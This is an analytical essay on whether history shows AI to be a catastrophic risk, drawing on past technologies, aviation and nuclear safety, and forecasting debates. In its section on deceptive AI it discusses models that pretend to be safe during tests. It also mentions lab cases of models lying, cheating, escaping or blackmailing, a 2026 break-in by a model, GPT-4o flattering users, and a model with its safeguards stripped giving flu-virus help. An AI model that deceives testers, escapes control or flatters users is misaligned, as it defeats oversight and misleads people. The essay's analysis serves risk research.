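Bostrom finds several civilisations destroyed by other people's inventions, but none destroyed by its own. The ships and weapons that let Europeans cross oceans and conquer were, in his terms, close to a black ball for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The three-masted sailing ship is one of the 24 general-purpose technologies. In 2019 researchers at University College London estimated that about 56 million people in the Americas, around a tenth of the world's population, had died by 1600, mostly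 from diseases that Europeans brought. If the ship counts as a technology that led to a catastrophe, then at least 1 of the 24 did so, rather than none, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 2 in 26 chance, or 7.7 percent, of doing the same. The count is therefore zero only if catastrophe means human extinction.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Another reason to distrust a record without human extinction is that nobody could observe any other kind. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom explored this problem in a 2010 paper, "Anthropic Shadow", mainly in relation to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

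Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption, and an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, 50 have one and keep some inhabitants, and 450 lose everyone. If the people on the 550 inhabited planets compared their histories, they would find an eruption on only 50 of them and estimate the risk at about 9 percent, when it was actually 50 percent. If eruptions always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have an eruption in its history, however great the danger.

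A reader of the *Toy model* post raised the same worry about inventions. Even if the chance of extinction had been 10 percent a year since the eighteenth century, anyone still alive to apply Laplace's rule would see 250 years without extinction.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this reasoning in a 2024 paper, "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow". Thomas accepts that nobody can discover an extinction in their own past but denies that this biases estimates of the risk the way survivorship bias does. If the risk were 10 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving the reader's 250 years would be 0.9^250, or about 1 in 275 billion. People who find themselves alive after such a period therefore have an excellent reason to think the risk was lower. The philosopher John Leslie makes a similar point with a well-known story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of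 whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

The disagreement is over whether to count survival as evidence or take it for granted before looking at the evidence. If safer planets have a 1 percent chance of an eruption, about 990 out of 1,000 of them end up inhabited with a clean record, meaning no eruption, compared with 500 out of 1,000 dangerous planets. If survival counts as evidence, a clean record is about twice as likely on a safe planet. If people must take their survival for granted, they should compare only inhabited planets. A clean record then has a probability of 99.9 percent on the safe ones and 91 percent on the dangerous ones, so they learn almost nothing from it about which kind they live on.

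Treating survival as evidence seems more reasonable, since people do this in every other situation where they might have died. The clean record would then keep most of its usual weight as evidence. In any case, the problem affects only disasters that leave few or no survivors. If a disaster killed 15 percent of humanity, many people would survive to record it.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that a species that has lasted 200,000 years almost certainly has less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of natural extinction in any given year. They tested several models of survivorship bias and found it was unlikely to change the result much. But they said no similar guarantee was possible for dangers that people create, because most of those 200,000 years came before anyone could create them.

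### Which past cases resemble AI

The simplest reference class for AI is technology in general. This class is large, and some people argue that a broad class is the only honest choice because nobody has a superintelligence to test. But technology includes hair clips, insulin pumps, computer viruses and nerve gas, which have very little in common. People who say that technology has nearly always been good often leave out weapons without noticing. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but the average is useful only if AI resembles the earlier technologies.

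Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this mistake because they use electricity and cars only to predict how people will adopt AI. Their critics reply that AI may not even follow the same pattern of adoption.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users. Hospitals were slow to adopt tools for predicting sepsis because somebody had to buy and install them and train the staff, but doctors could start asking ChatGPT about their patients without any of this. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

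Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures like these. They note that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also argue that comparing how fast chatbots and personal computers spread is unfair, because trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a personal computer once did. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff policy from a single session.

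The doctors' use of AI shows that people can adopt it without waiting for their institutions, which was rarely possible with electric motors. But a doctor who consults a chatbot still decides on the treatment. These figures are much better evidence of how quickly AI spreads than of whether it could escape anyone's control.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the same essay, grants that adoption will be slow but argues that this is evidence about institutions and tells us very little about AI itself. Earlier technologies helped people act on their ideas, whereas AI can also come up with ideas. The reply gives chess as an example. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer played as a team, and he argued for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner had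 become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people working with AI to stay ahead of AI on its own in most fields, and they treat chess as an exception because it is a simple game with few sources of error. They may be right about some fields, but no earlier general-purpose technology raised the question of whether it would do better without a human partner.

Some advocates therefore prefer a different reference class, the arrival of a more capable agent. Manheim suggested something similar when he compared AI to a new species. At least four other kinds of human were alive within the past 100,000 years: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small-bodied species on islands in south-east Asia. All four died out, and Bostrom thinks the superior technology of modern humans probably contributed to the loss of the first two. With four extinctions in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability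 of 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, that the next case would also end in extinction.

That number is no more trustworthy than the others. A changing climate may have killed off some of these populations, and many people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. Modern humans also competed with these populations for land and food, whereas people design AI and decide what to train it for. Most species that humans have met are less capable than humans and still exist. Some, such as dogs and chickens, are far more numerous than they would otherwise be, though that doesn't mean they live well. The comparison can't prove the main claim in dispute, that an AI would want the same resources as people and would be free to take them. An advocate who cites the Neanderthals has to argue for that claim separately.

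People often choose a reference class to match what they already believe about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely a philosophical disagreement about technological change rather than a technical one about AI. People who expect a transformation often think of history as a curve that keeps getting steeper. The idea is much older than computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal mining was growing and inferred a general law of acceleration from it. He predicted that by 2025 the curve of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

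Adams is a good warning against extending a curve for a century, but assuming that the world will change slowly can fail just as badly. The AI Futures Project recalls a March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about reactions to the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were rising, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right. The group concedes that one could answer with a failed scare, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But in 2020 anyone could measure the growth that the warning was about, and those measurements were a better guide than stories about past warnings, whether right or wrong.

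### What nuclear history is good for

Weapons are a smaller and grimmer reference class than technology in general, and nuclear weapons are by far its most popular member. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. To be included, a study had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on the nuclear past, examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and make recommendations.

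These rules probably favour writers who find the comparison helpful, since someone who thinks it useless is unlikely to write a study drawing lessons from it. Even so, the studies list many ways in which it misleads:

- Nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Scholars therefore tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, although competition over military AI could become one.
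- Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is much harder to find and changes quickly. Computer chips are easier to track than software, but they aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium.
- Once somebody releases a trained model, others can copy it. Nothing in the nuclear world works like that.
- Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead the development of AI.
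- The bombing of Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous. There is no such agreement about AI.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful, because several of its uses don't require AI to be much like a bomb. One use is to borrow concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower held back from attacking partly because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the computing infrastructure needed to build it.

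Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Ord concludes from this that an AI developer shouldn't count on secrecy to preserve its lead and put off safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead could easily fail for the same reason. But governments did seriously discuss the plan, which makes it harder to dismiss equally ambitious proposals for AI as unthinkable.

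These lessons are about what to do if AI is dangerous, and none helps much in estimating how dangerous it is. Some authors Hatz reviews stress that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with different decisions. Even for nuclear war, the record only loosely limits estimates of the risk. By the 5 percent test used above, 81 years without a nuclear attack are compatible with a risk as high as 3.6 percent a year.

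### What would show that AI is different

Some observations could settle which class AI belongs to, though past cases can't. The most important is whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether the better AI that results speeds it up further. Electricity helped engineers build better power stations, but people still had to design them.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will take over AI development gradually. It compares its own forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. Gradual progress fits both views, so it wouldn't show which is right. They disagree about whether the speed-up from automation will keep growing.

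A speed-up can grow only if AI helps with the slowest parts of the work. Suppose AI makes half of a research project ten times as fast and can't help with the rest. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, the project takes 0.19 of the original time and is 5.3 times as fast. Writing code was the easy part to automate, but researchers still had to decide which experiments were worth running and wait for expensive computers to run them.

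*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that harder part in October by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. The study compared each model with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that the best models that December were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

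This is strong evidence that AI has begun to take over the judgement in research as well as the typing, but it has clear limits. The test has only eight problems, all much shorter than a research programme at an AI company, where a single training run can take months. Being 2.3 times as efficient on the test doesn't make a whole laboratory 2.3 times as fast. The trend is also less than a year old and could flatten out at any time.

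The best public figure for how much AI speeds up work inside a company is still METR's estimate, based on limited evidence, that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. That is a large speedup, but AI could produce it by doing half of the work almost instantly and none of the rest. A fivefold or tenfold speedup would be much harder to explain that way.

If AI is accelerating its own development, the models should also start to improve faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, the group reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. One model above the trend doesn't prove the trend has changed. Companies are also spending much more on computing,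 which could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested something similar. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. If people are near the limit, one would expect a tie, so the prediction has held so far. It would fail if AI pulled well ahead in the next few rounds.

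These measurements test whether electricity, cars and the internet are still good guides to how AI will develop, and so whether people can count on having decades to adapt. They are not direct evidence about whether a superintelligence would harm anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity will look considerably better than it does now if the speed-up in research stays near twofold for several years while the models keep improving. But if the speed-up doubles again within a year or so, AI will have no precedent among earlier general-purpose technologies.

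## Whether there would be time to learn from mistakes

People corrected most past technological harms only after someone had suffered from them. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will do some damage and still expect people to put it right. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk reply that this works only if people can still notice the mistake and try again.

Nielsen uses the term "safety loop" for the process of noticing a harm, tracing it to its cause and correcting it. He argues that markets make this loop run quickly when a product harms its customers immediately and visibly. His main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner.

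### What the Comet's makers learned, and how

The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later one broke up in a thunderstorm after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board, and investigators blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing 35. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified every part its engineers could imagine causing the crash. Flights resumed on 23 March with the cause still unknown. About two weeks later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the authorities grounded them all.

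Government scientists then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into it to imitate the pressure of flight. It tore open at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. The squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners, and every flight weakened the metal there a little more. Salvage crews had meanwhile recovered most of the Elba aircraft from the sea, and its wreckage had the same kind of crack after only 1,290 flights.

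De Havilland had tested the design thoroughly, and its test cabin had lasted 16,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier pumped that cabin up to twice its normal pressure, which hardened the metal at the window corners and made it last far longer than the cabins of aircraft in passenger service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that both the company and the regulator had believed a cabin that survived double pressure would never fail from fatigue. In 1956 a new British rule required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

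Nielsen writes that the Comet was discontinued, but a redesigned version returned in 1958. By then other companies had learned from the crashes and were overtaking de Havilland with safer jets.

This learning was fast but less smooth than Nielsen's short account suggests. The airline put the Comet back into service before anyone knew what was wrong, and 21 more people died. The market also had a lot of help from government scientists, a naval search for wreckage and a public inquiry. De Havilland cooperated fully with the inquiry, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had controlled the research into their own product.

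The Comet case suggests four conditions for learning from a mistake:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators can find its cause, or at least enough of the cause to prevent a repeat.
3. Somebody with the power to act has a reason to.
4. Enough people and institutions survive to try again.

An airliner crash easily meets the first condition. It also meets the third, because airlines won't buy an aircraft that passengers are afraid to board. Leaded petrol and CFCs caused damage slowly, and mostly to people other than the buyer, so governments had to end their use with laws and a treaty. Even when customers bear the risk, companies may not respond. Nielsen notes that many car makers opposed seat-belt laws for a long time.

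Nielsen thinks that the worse people expect a collective danger to be, the better they respond to it, and gives the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples. But this requires people to agree on the danger. He sees enormous barriers to such agreement about superintelligence, and says that some companies, out of self-interest, have begun to sow doubt about the threat.

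### The case for deliberate trial and error

The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, tried to explain why risky civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States despite many dire warnings. They found "a surprisingly intelligent process" rather than the bungling by regulators they had expected, although they thought luck had also played a part.

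Ordinary trial and error, they argue, requires errors with bearable effects and feedback that is fairly prompt and understandable. When a problem doesn't meet these requirements, they recommend changing it so that trial and error becomes safe, rather than trying to calculate the right answer in advance, which people won't know enough to do. The table gives the book's main examples.

| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
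|---|---|---|
| None | Government budgets | Ordinary trial and error |
| Feedback comes too late | Enriching uranium during the Second World War | Try several methods at once |
| Feedback is hard to interpret | Police tactics against crime | Run controlled pilot programmes |
| An error could be catastrophic | Splicing genes from one organism into another | Limit the possible damage first, then experiment |
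| An error could be catastrophic and there is no useful feedback | An international crisis | Rehearse with simulations |

Gene splicing is the book's model case. In the mid-1970s, some scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, including the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases they could think of. As reassuring results came in, the agency gradually relaxed its rules and eventually dropped all the bans. By the time the book was published, scientists had done thousands of experiments with no known harm to anyone's health.

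A sceptic could recommend the same sequence for AI. Developers would confine a new model, test it for the worst behaviour they could imagine, and give it more freedom as it passed. On this view, nobody needs to know beforehand whether superintelligence is dangerous, because people would find out in small steps.

The book's record covers only the United States and leaves out military technology. The 1984 leak from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people, therefore doesn't count against it. But the book was too pessimistic about the ozone layer. Morone and Woodhouse thought international action was improbable, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

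Their chapter on nuclear power gives a reason for caution about copying the gene-splicing model. Regulators at first relied on containment buildings strong enough to withstand the worst credible accident. By the mid-1960s reactors had grown so large that nobody could guarantee the buildings would hold, and regulators had to concentrate on preventing a meltdown instead. The same could happen with AI, since a barrier that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. The escapes from test environments in 2026 show that some barriers are already unreliable.

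The economist Joshua Gans also prefers experiments to a halt. In his 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he starts from Midgley's two famous inventions and accepts that AI will probably have harmful effects that nobody can foresee and will be hard to reverse. He grants that a pause may be advisable, but calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma. He recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, continual research to spot bad effects as soon as they appear, and changes that would make it easier to stop using AI.

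Small experiments would probably have missed the harm from both of Midgley's inventions. The seven-month study of petrol workers in 1925 found no good grounds for a ban, and a trial with a few hundred refrigerators could not have released enough CFCs to make a hole in the ozone layer. Gans's other two proposals fit the history better. Independent measurements of lead in people and of ozone over Antarctica eventually revealed the harm, and affordable substitutes made it possible to stop using leaded petrol and CFCs.

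### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, saw a basic obstacle to this kind of learning. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist any change. Gans gives social media as an example. Many people now believe that it damages children's mental health, but it is so widespread that there is no simple way to regulate it.

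*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of experience and concludes that it is real but seldom disabling. People often know more at the start than Collingridge assumed, because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still emits gases that chemists understand. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads but did eventually clean them up. The article adds that such delays are tolerable only if natural systems can withstand the damage in the meantime without suddenly collapsing.

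In other cases, people knew little about the danger but could control the technology well. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail. But there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that a meltdown would be terrible, so engineers can build in several layers of protection. Gene splicing was also easy to control, because public agencies paid for much of the research. According to the article, though, its good record may mean either that the scientists managed the risk well or that they took a reckless gamble and were lucky.

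The article lists AI among the hard cases because the term covers so many different capabilities that a rule aimed at "AI" could easily miss the dangerous ones. That is fair for AI as a whole, but the most advanced models are in some ways more like reactors, because a few companies train them in enormous data centres that governments can find and inspect. Regulating them like reactors would still require agreement about the danger, which is lacking.

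This control may not last. Nielsen recalls that GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive when OpenAI released it in 2020. Four years later, anyone could download many better models, some of which had cost relatively little to train. If the first superintelligence became cheap to copy as quickly, people would face a fast version of Collingridge's dilemma, with at most a few years to learn what was wrong with it while they could still stop others from building one.

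### Rocket engineers and alchemists

*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI developers don't understand their product well enough to learn from its failures. It compares two groups who did dangerous work.

The first example is the engineers of NASA's Apollo programme. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The engineers knew every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and worked out that it had been so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials and the crew could not open the hatch in time. By Yudkowsky and Soares's count, fifteen of the next sixteen missions worked, and six of the seven that tried to land on the Moon did so. They say that American aviation has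 learned from its crashes just as carefully, and now has less than one fatal accident per twenty million flight hours.

The other group is alchemists, who saw their colleagues go mad but kept using mercury because they didn't know it was the poison. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are closer to the alchemists. When a model does something nobody wanted, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out what caused it.

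The comparison with alchemists is a little unfair to AI researchers, because people can often prevent a harm that they only partly understand. NASA never proved which wire started the Apollo 1 fire, but it still made the next spacecraft much safer by using fewer flammable materials, changing the mixture of gases used on the launch pad and fitting a hatch that opened quickly. Strict limits on what an AI can access would similarly reduce the damage, whatever was going wrong inside the model.

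But partial understanding can also mislead. De Havilland's changes after the Elba crash addressed every cause its engineers had thought of, but they had missed the real one. NASA's changes worked because its engineers knew what had turned a spark into a disaster. For AI, it isn't yet clear that anyone has a complete list of the ways a very capable system could do serious harm.

### A system that behaves well until it no longer needs to

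Advocates fear that an AI, unlike the Comet's cabin, might be pretending when it passes its tests. It would have a reason to pretend if it had aims its developers would reject and understood that they would retrain it if they discovered those aims.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is only pretending to be safe, and that a safe AI would pass every test. If a deceptive AI would also pass every test, a thousand passes should leave the estimate at 10 percent. But if a deceptive AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each test, it would have only a 37 percent chance of passing all thousand, and a thousand passes should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. After 5,000 passes, the estimate should be below 0.1 percent.

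Tests are therefore useful for catching a model that pretends clumsily, but almost useless if it pretends perfectly. Sceptics can reasonably expect clumsy pretence to come first, which would give developers time to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they list laboratory cases in which models lied, cheated, or tried to escape or blackmail people. They worry that developers will train away each clumsy attempt as it appears, which might make the model honest or might only remove the attempts that somebody could detect.

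Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for a machine that can detect when it is being tested. From 2009 to 2015 the company sold about 11 million cars with software that reduced pollution further during official emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. People had deliberately written the software to cheat the tests, and it couldn't adapt when the researchers changed their method. A capable AI might adapt, so testers would have to keep finding conditions it couldn't distinguish from real use.

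The Comet offers a more practical lesson here than Apollo 1. De Havilland's fatigue test gave a false result because earlier tests had strengthened the same cabin. Developers make a similar mistake if they train a model on the tests they later use to judge whether it is safe. The equivalent of the 1956 rule would be to keep some tests entirely out of training. That would not catch a model that faked safe behavior perfectly, but it would make a passing result more informative than it is now.

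### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger while there is still time to act. Many people who worry about AI hope for one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear one is unlikely, because a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people a chance to shut it down. They also don't expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

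If they are right, any warning shot would come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real problem was bad people, and that defending against the next attack required building a better AI quickly.

Some past disasters have changed policy much more than others. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects events that campaigners used to argue for new rules.

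| Event | Direct harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the Tuskegee study, 1972 | Researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated | A 1974 law that led to review boards for research on people |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter rules, and no new US reactors started for decades |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Deaths from a brain disease | A rise in European opposition to genetically modified food |
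| COVID-19 | Millions of deaths | No significant change in the rules for risky virus research |

The size of the response had little to do with the size of the harm in these cases. An accident that caused no measurable injuries helped stop an industry from growing, while a pandemic left a field of research mostly unchanged. Mad cow disease had no real connection with genetic modification. The list can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because AI Impacts chose events that were already well known in policy debates, and it says it researched some of them less thoroughly than others.

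*Will there be warning shots?* discusses COVID-19 in more detail than any other case. Before the pandemic, some experts had worried about laboratory leaks and "gain-of-function" research, which can make a virus deadlier or more contagious. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers perform and which have brought little benefit. But in August 2025 the research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become more political.

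They acknowledge one exception: the US government had by then moved towards ending public funding for this work. It had stopped funding some of it in 2014, after a series of laboratory mishaps that killed nobody, and resumed in 2017. The government therefore acted quickly after the mishaps but took five years to act after a pandemic. COVID-19 also led to some very fast learning in other fields. Companies had effective vaccines in use within a year of the first publication of the virus's genetic sequence, partly because scientists had been working on the methods for years.

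Preparation probably matters more than the size of the disaster. Three Mile Island had such a large effect partly because regulators were already tightening the rules and companies were already cancelling reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments were ready to propose one. A sceptic could take the same example as a reason to fear overreaction to a minor incident.

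### Chatbots that flattered their users

AI already has a short record of mistakes and corrections. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise users extravagantly, even for plainly bad ideas. Users noticed almost immediately and shared examples online. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation within about a week.

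OpenAI said that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like flattery, so the signal rewarded it and weakened other signals that had limited it. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it, so it released the update.

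In some ways this correction was faster than the Comet's. The harm was obvious, the company could find at least part of the cause, bad publicity gave it a reason to act, and it could restore the old version without recalling anything. The case gives the sceptics good evidence that developers can quickly reverse a visible fault in a product that runs on their own computers.

It also exposes a weakness in the idea that customers' reactions keep a product safe. Nielsen cites training on human feedback as an example of the safety loop in AI. In this case customer feedback helped cause the fault, because customers rewarded something that was bad for some of them, whereas airline passengers don't reward a defect like metal fatigue.

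Milder flattery was also much harder to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that it was still a problem, months after reports linking chatbots to psychosis and suicide among vulnerable users. That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good until February 2026. This was an unusually quick example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the model had been out for only fifteen months when users first protested.

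Yudkowsky and Soares went too far in claiming that nobody can analyse such a failure inside the model. In the summer of 2025, researchers working with Anthropic found patterns of activity in two small models that corresponded to flattery, and could use them to predict which training examples would increase it. Researchers therefore understand these models better than alchemists understood their materials, though far less well than engineers understand a spacecraft.

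### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government has since tested how quickly an advanced model can be taken off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored them. An executive order issued that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

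The withdrawal is clear evidence that a government can take a leading model away from its users using legal powers it already has, whereas getting leaded petrol off the market took decades. Access was restored after 19 days, and a government that can reverse a precaution that quickly may be more willing to take one. The quick reversal should also somewhat reassure sceptics who worry about the downsides of caution, at least when they compare it with the Japanese reactors that never restarted.

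The episode shows much less about detection. A government can order a withdrawal without knowing whether a model is dangerous, and it can restore a dangerous model by mistake, as the authorities did with the Comet airliner when they let it fly again in March 1954. The evidence on detection is less encouraging, because Anthropic was slow to discover the January break-in by one of its models and METR has doubts about the company's methods.

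Withdrawal also works only on models that stay on a company's own computers. Nielsen describes an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group with a model that anyone could download. The original version typically refused to help people obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but a version altered to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. No government could have recalled every copy. An AI that was pretending to be safe would also give nobody a reason to withdraw it until it could copy itself elsewhere.

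The models withdrawn in June did not resist, and their users managed without them for less than three weeks. Both could change as AI becomes more capable and as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on it. Gans's advice to make AI easier to stop using would be easiest to follow now. Governments and companies could regularly rehearse withdrawals, as pilots rehearse engine failures, so that they know before an emergency which services would stop working.

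## Whether history gives the two camps common ground

Advocates and sceptics have made at least two serious attempts to find out exactly where they disagree. In 2023, a group from both sides debated for eight weeks and ended almost as far apart as they began. Two years later, a smaller group published a list of eleven points of agreement, but they reached that agreement mostly by discussing the next few years rather than the past.

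### Eight weeks of argument

The eight-week project followed a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for concern.

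To test this, the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 advocates for April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The advocates were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the project, had recommended some of the advocates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median advocate 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

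| Question | Median advocate | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
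| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six of the advocates lowered their estimates. Three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Such a small change is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of researchers who had taken part in similar projects reported a clear shift in beliefs.

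The lower rows of the table show that the sceptics expected very capable AI this century and thought it could easily do terrible damage, but over a much longer period. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates. They thought of about 250 and collected forecasts on a few dozen. The question that was expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world.

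For a typical pair, the sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the advocate put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reached that conclusion, the advocate would go up to 30.5 percent and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If METR did not, the advocate would come down to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. The sceptic would barely move either way. Between them, the pair gave the finding about a 22 percent chance, so afterwards they should expect a gap of

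0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best question anyone came up with would therefore narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one, and only if nothing alarming happened. The median sceptic would react more strongly to the finding than the sceptic in this pair, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave it only a 1 percent chance of occurring.

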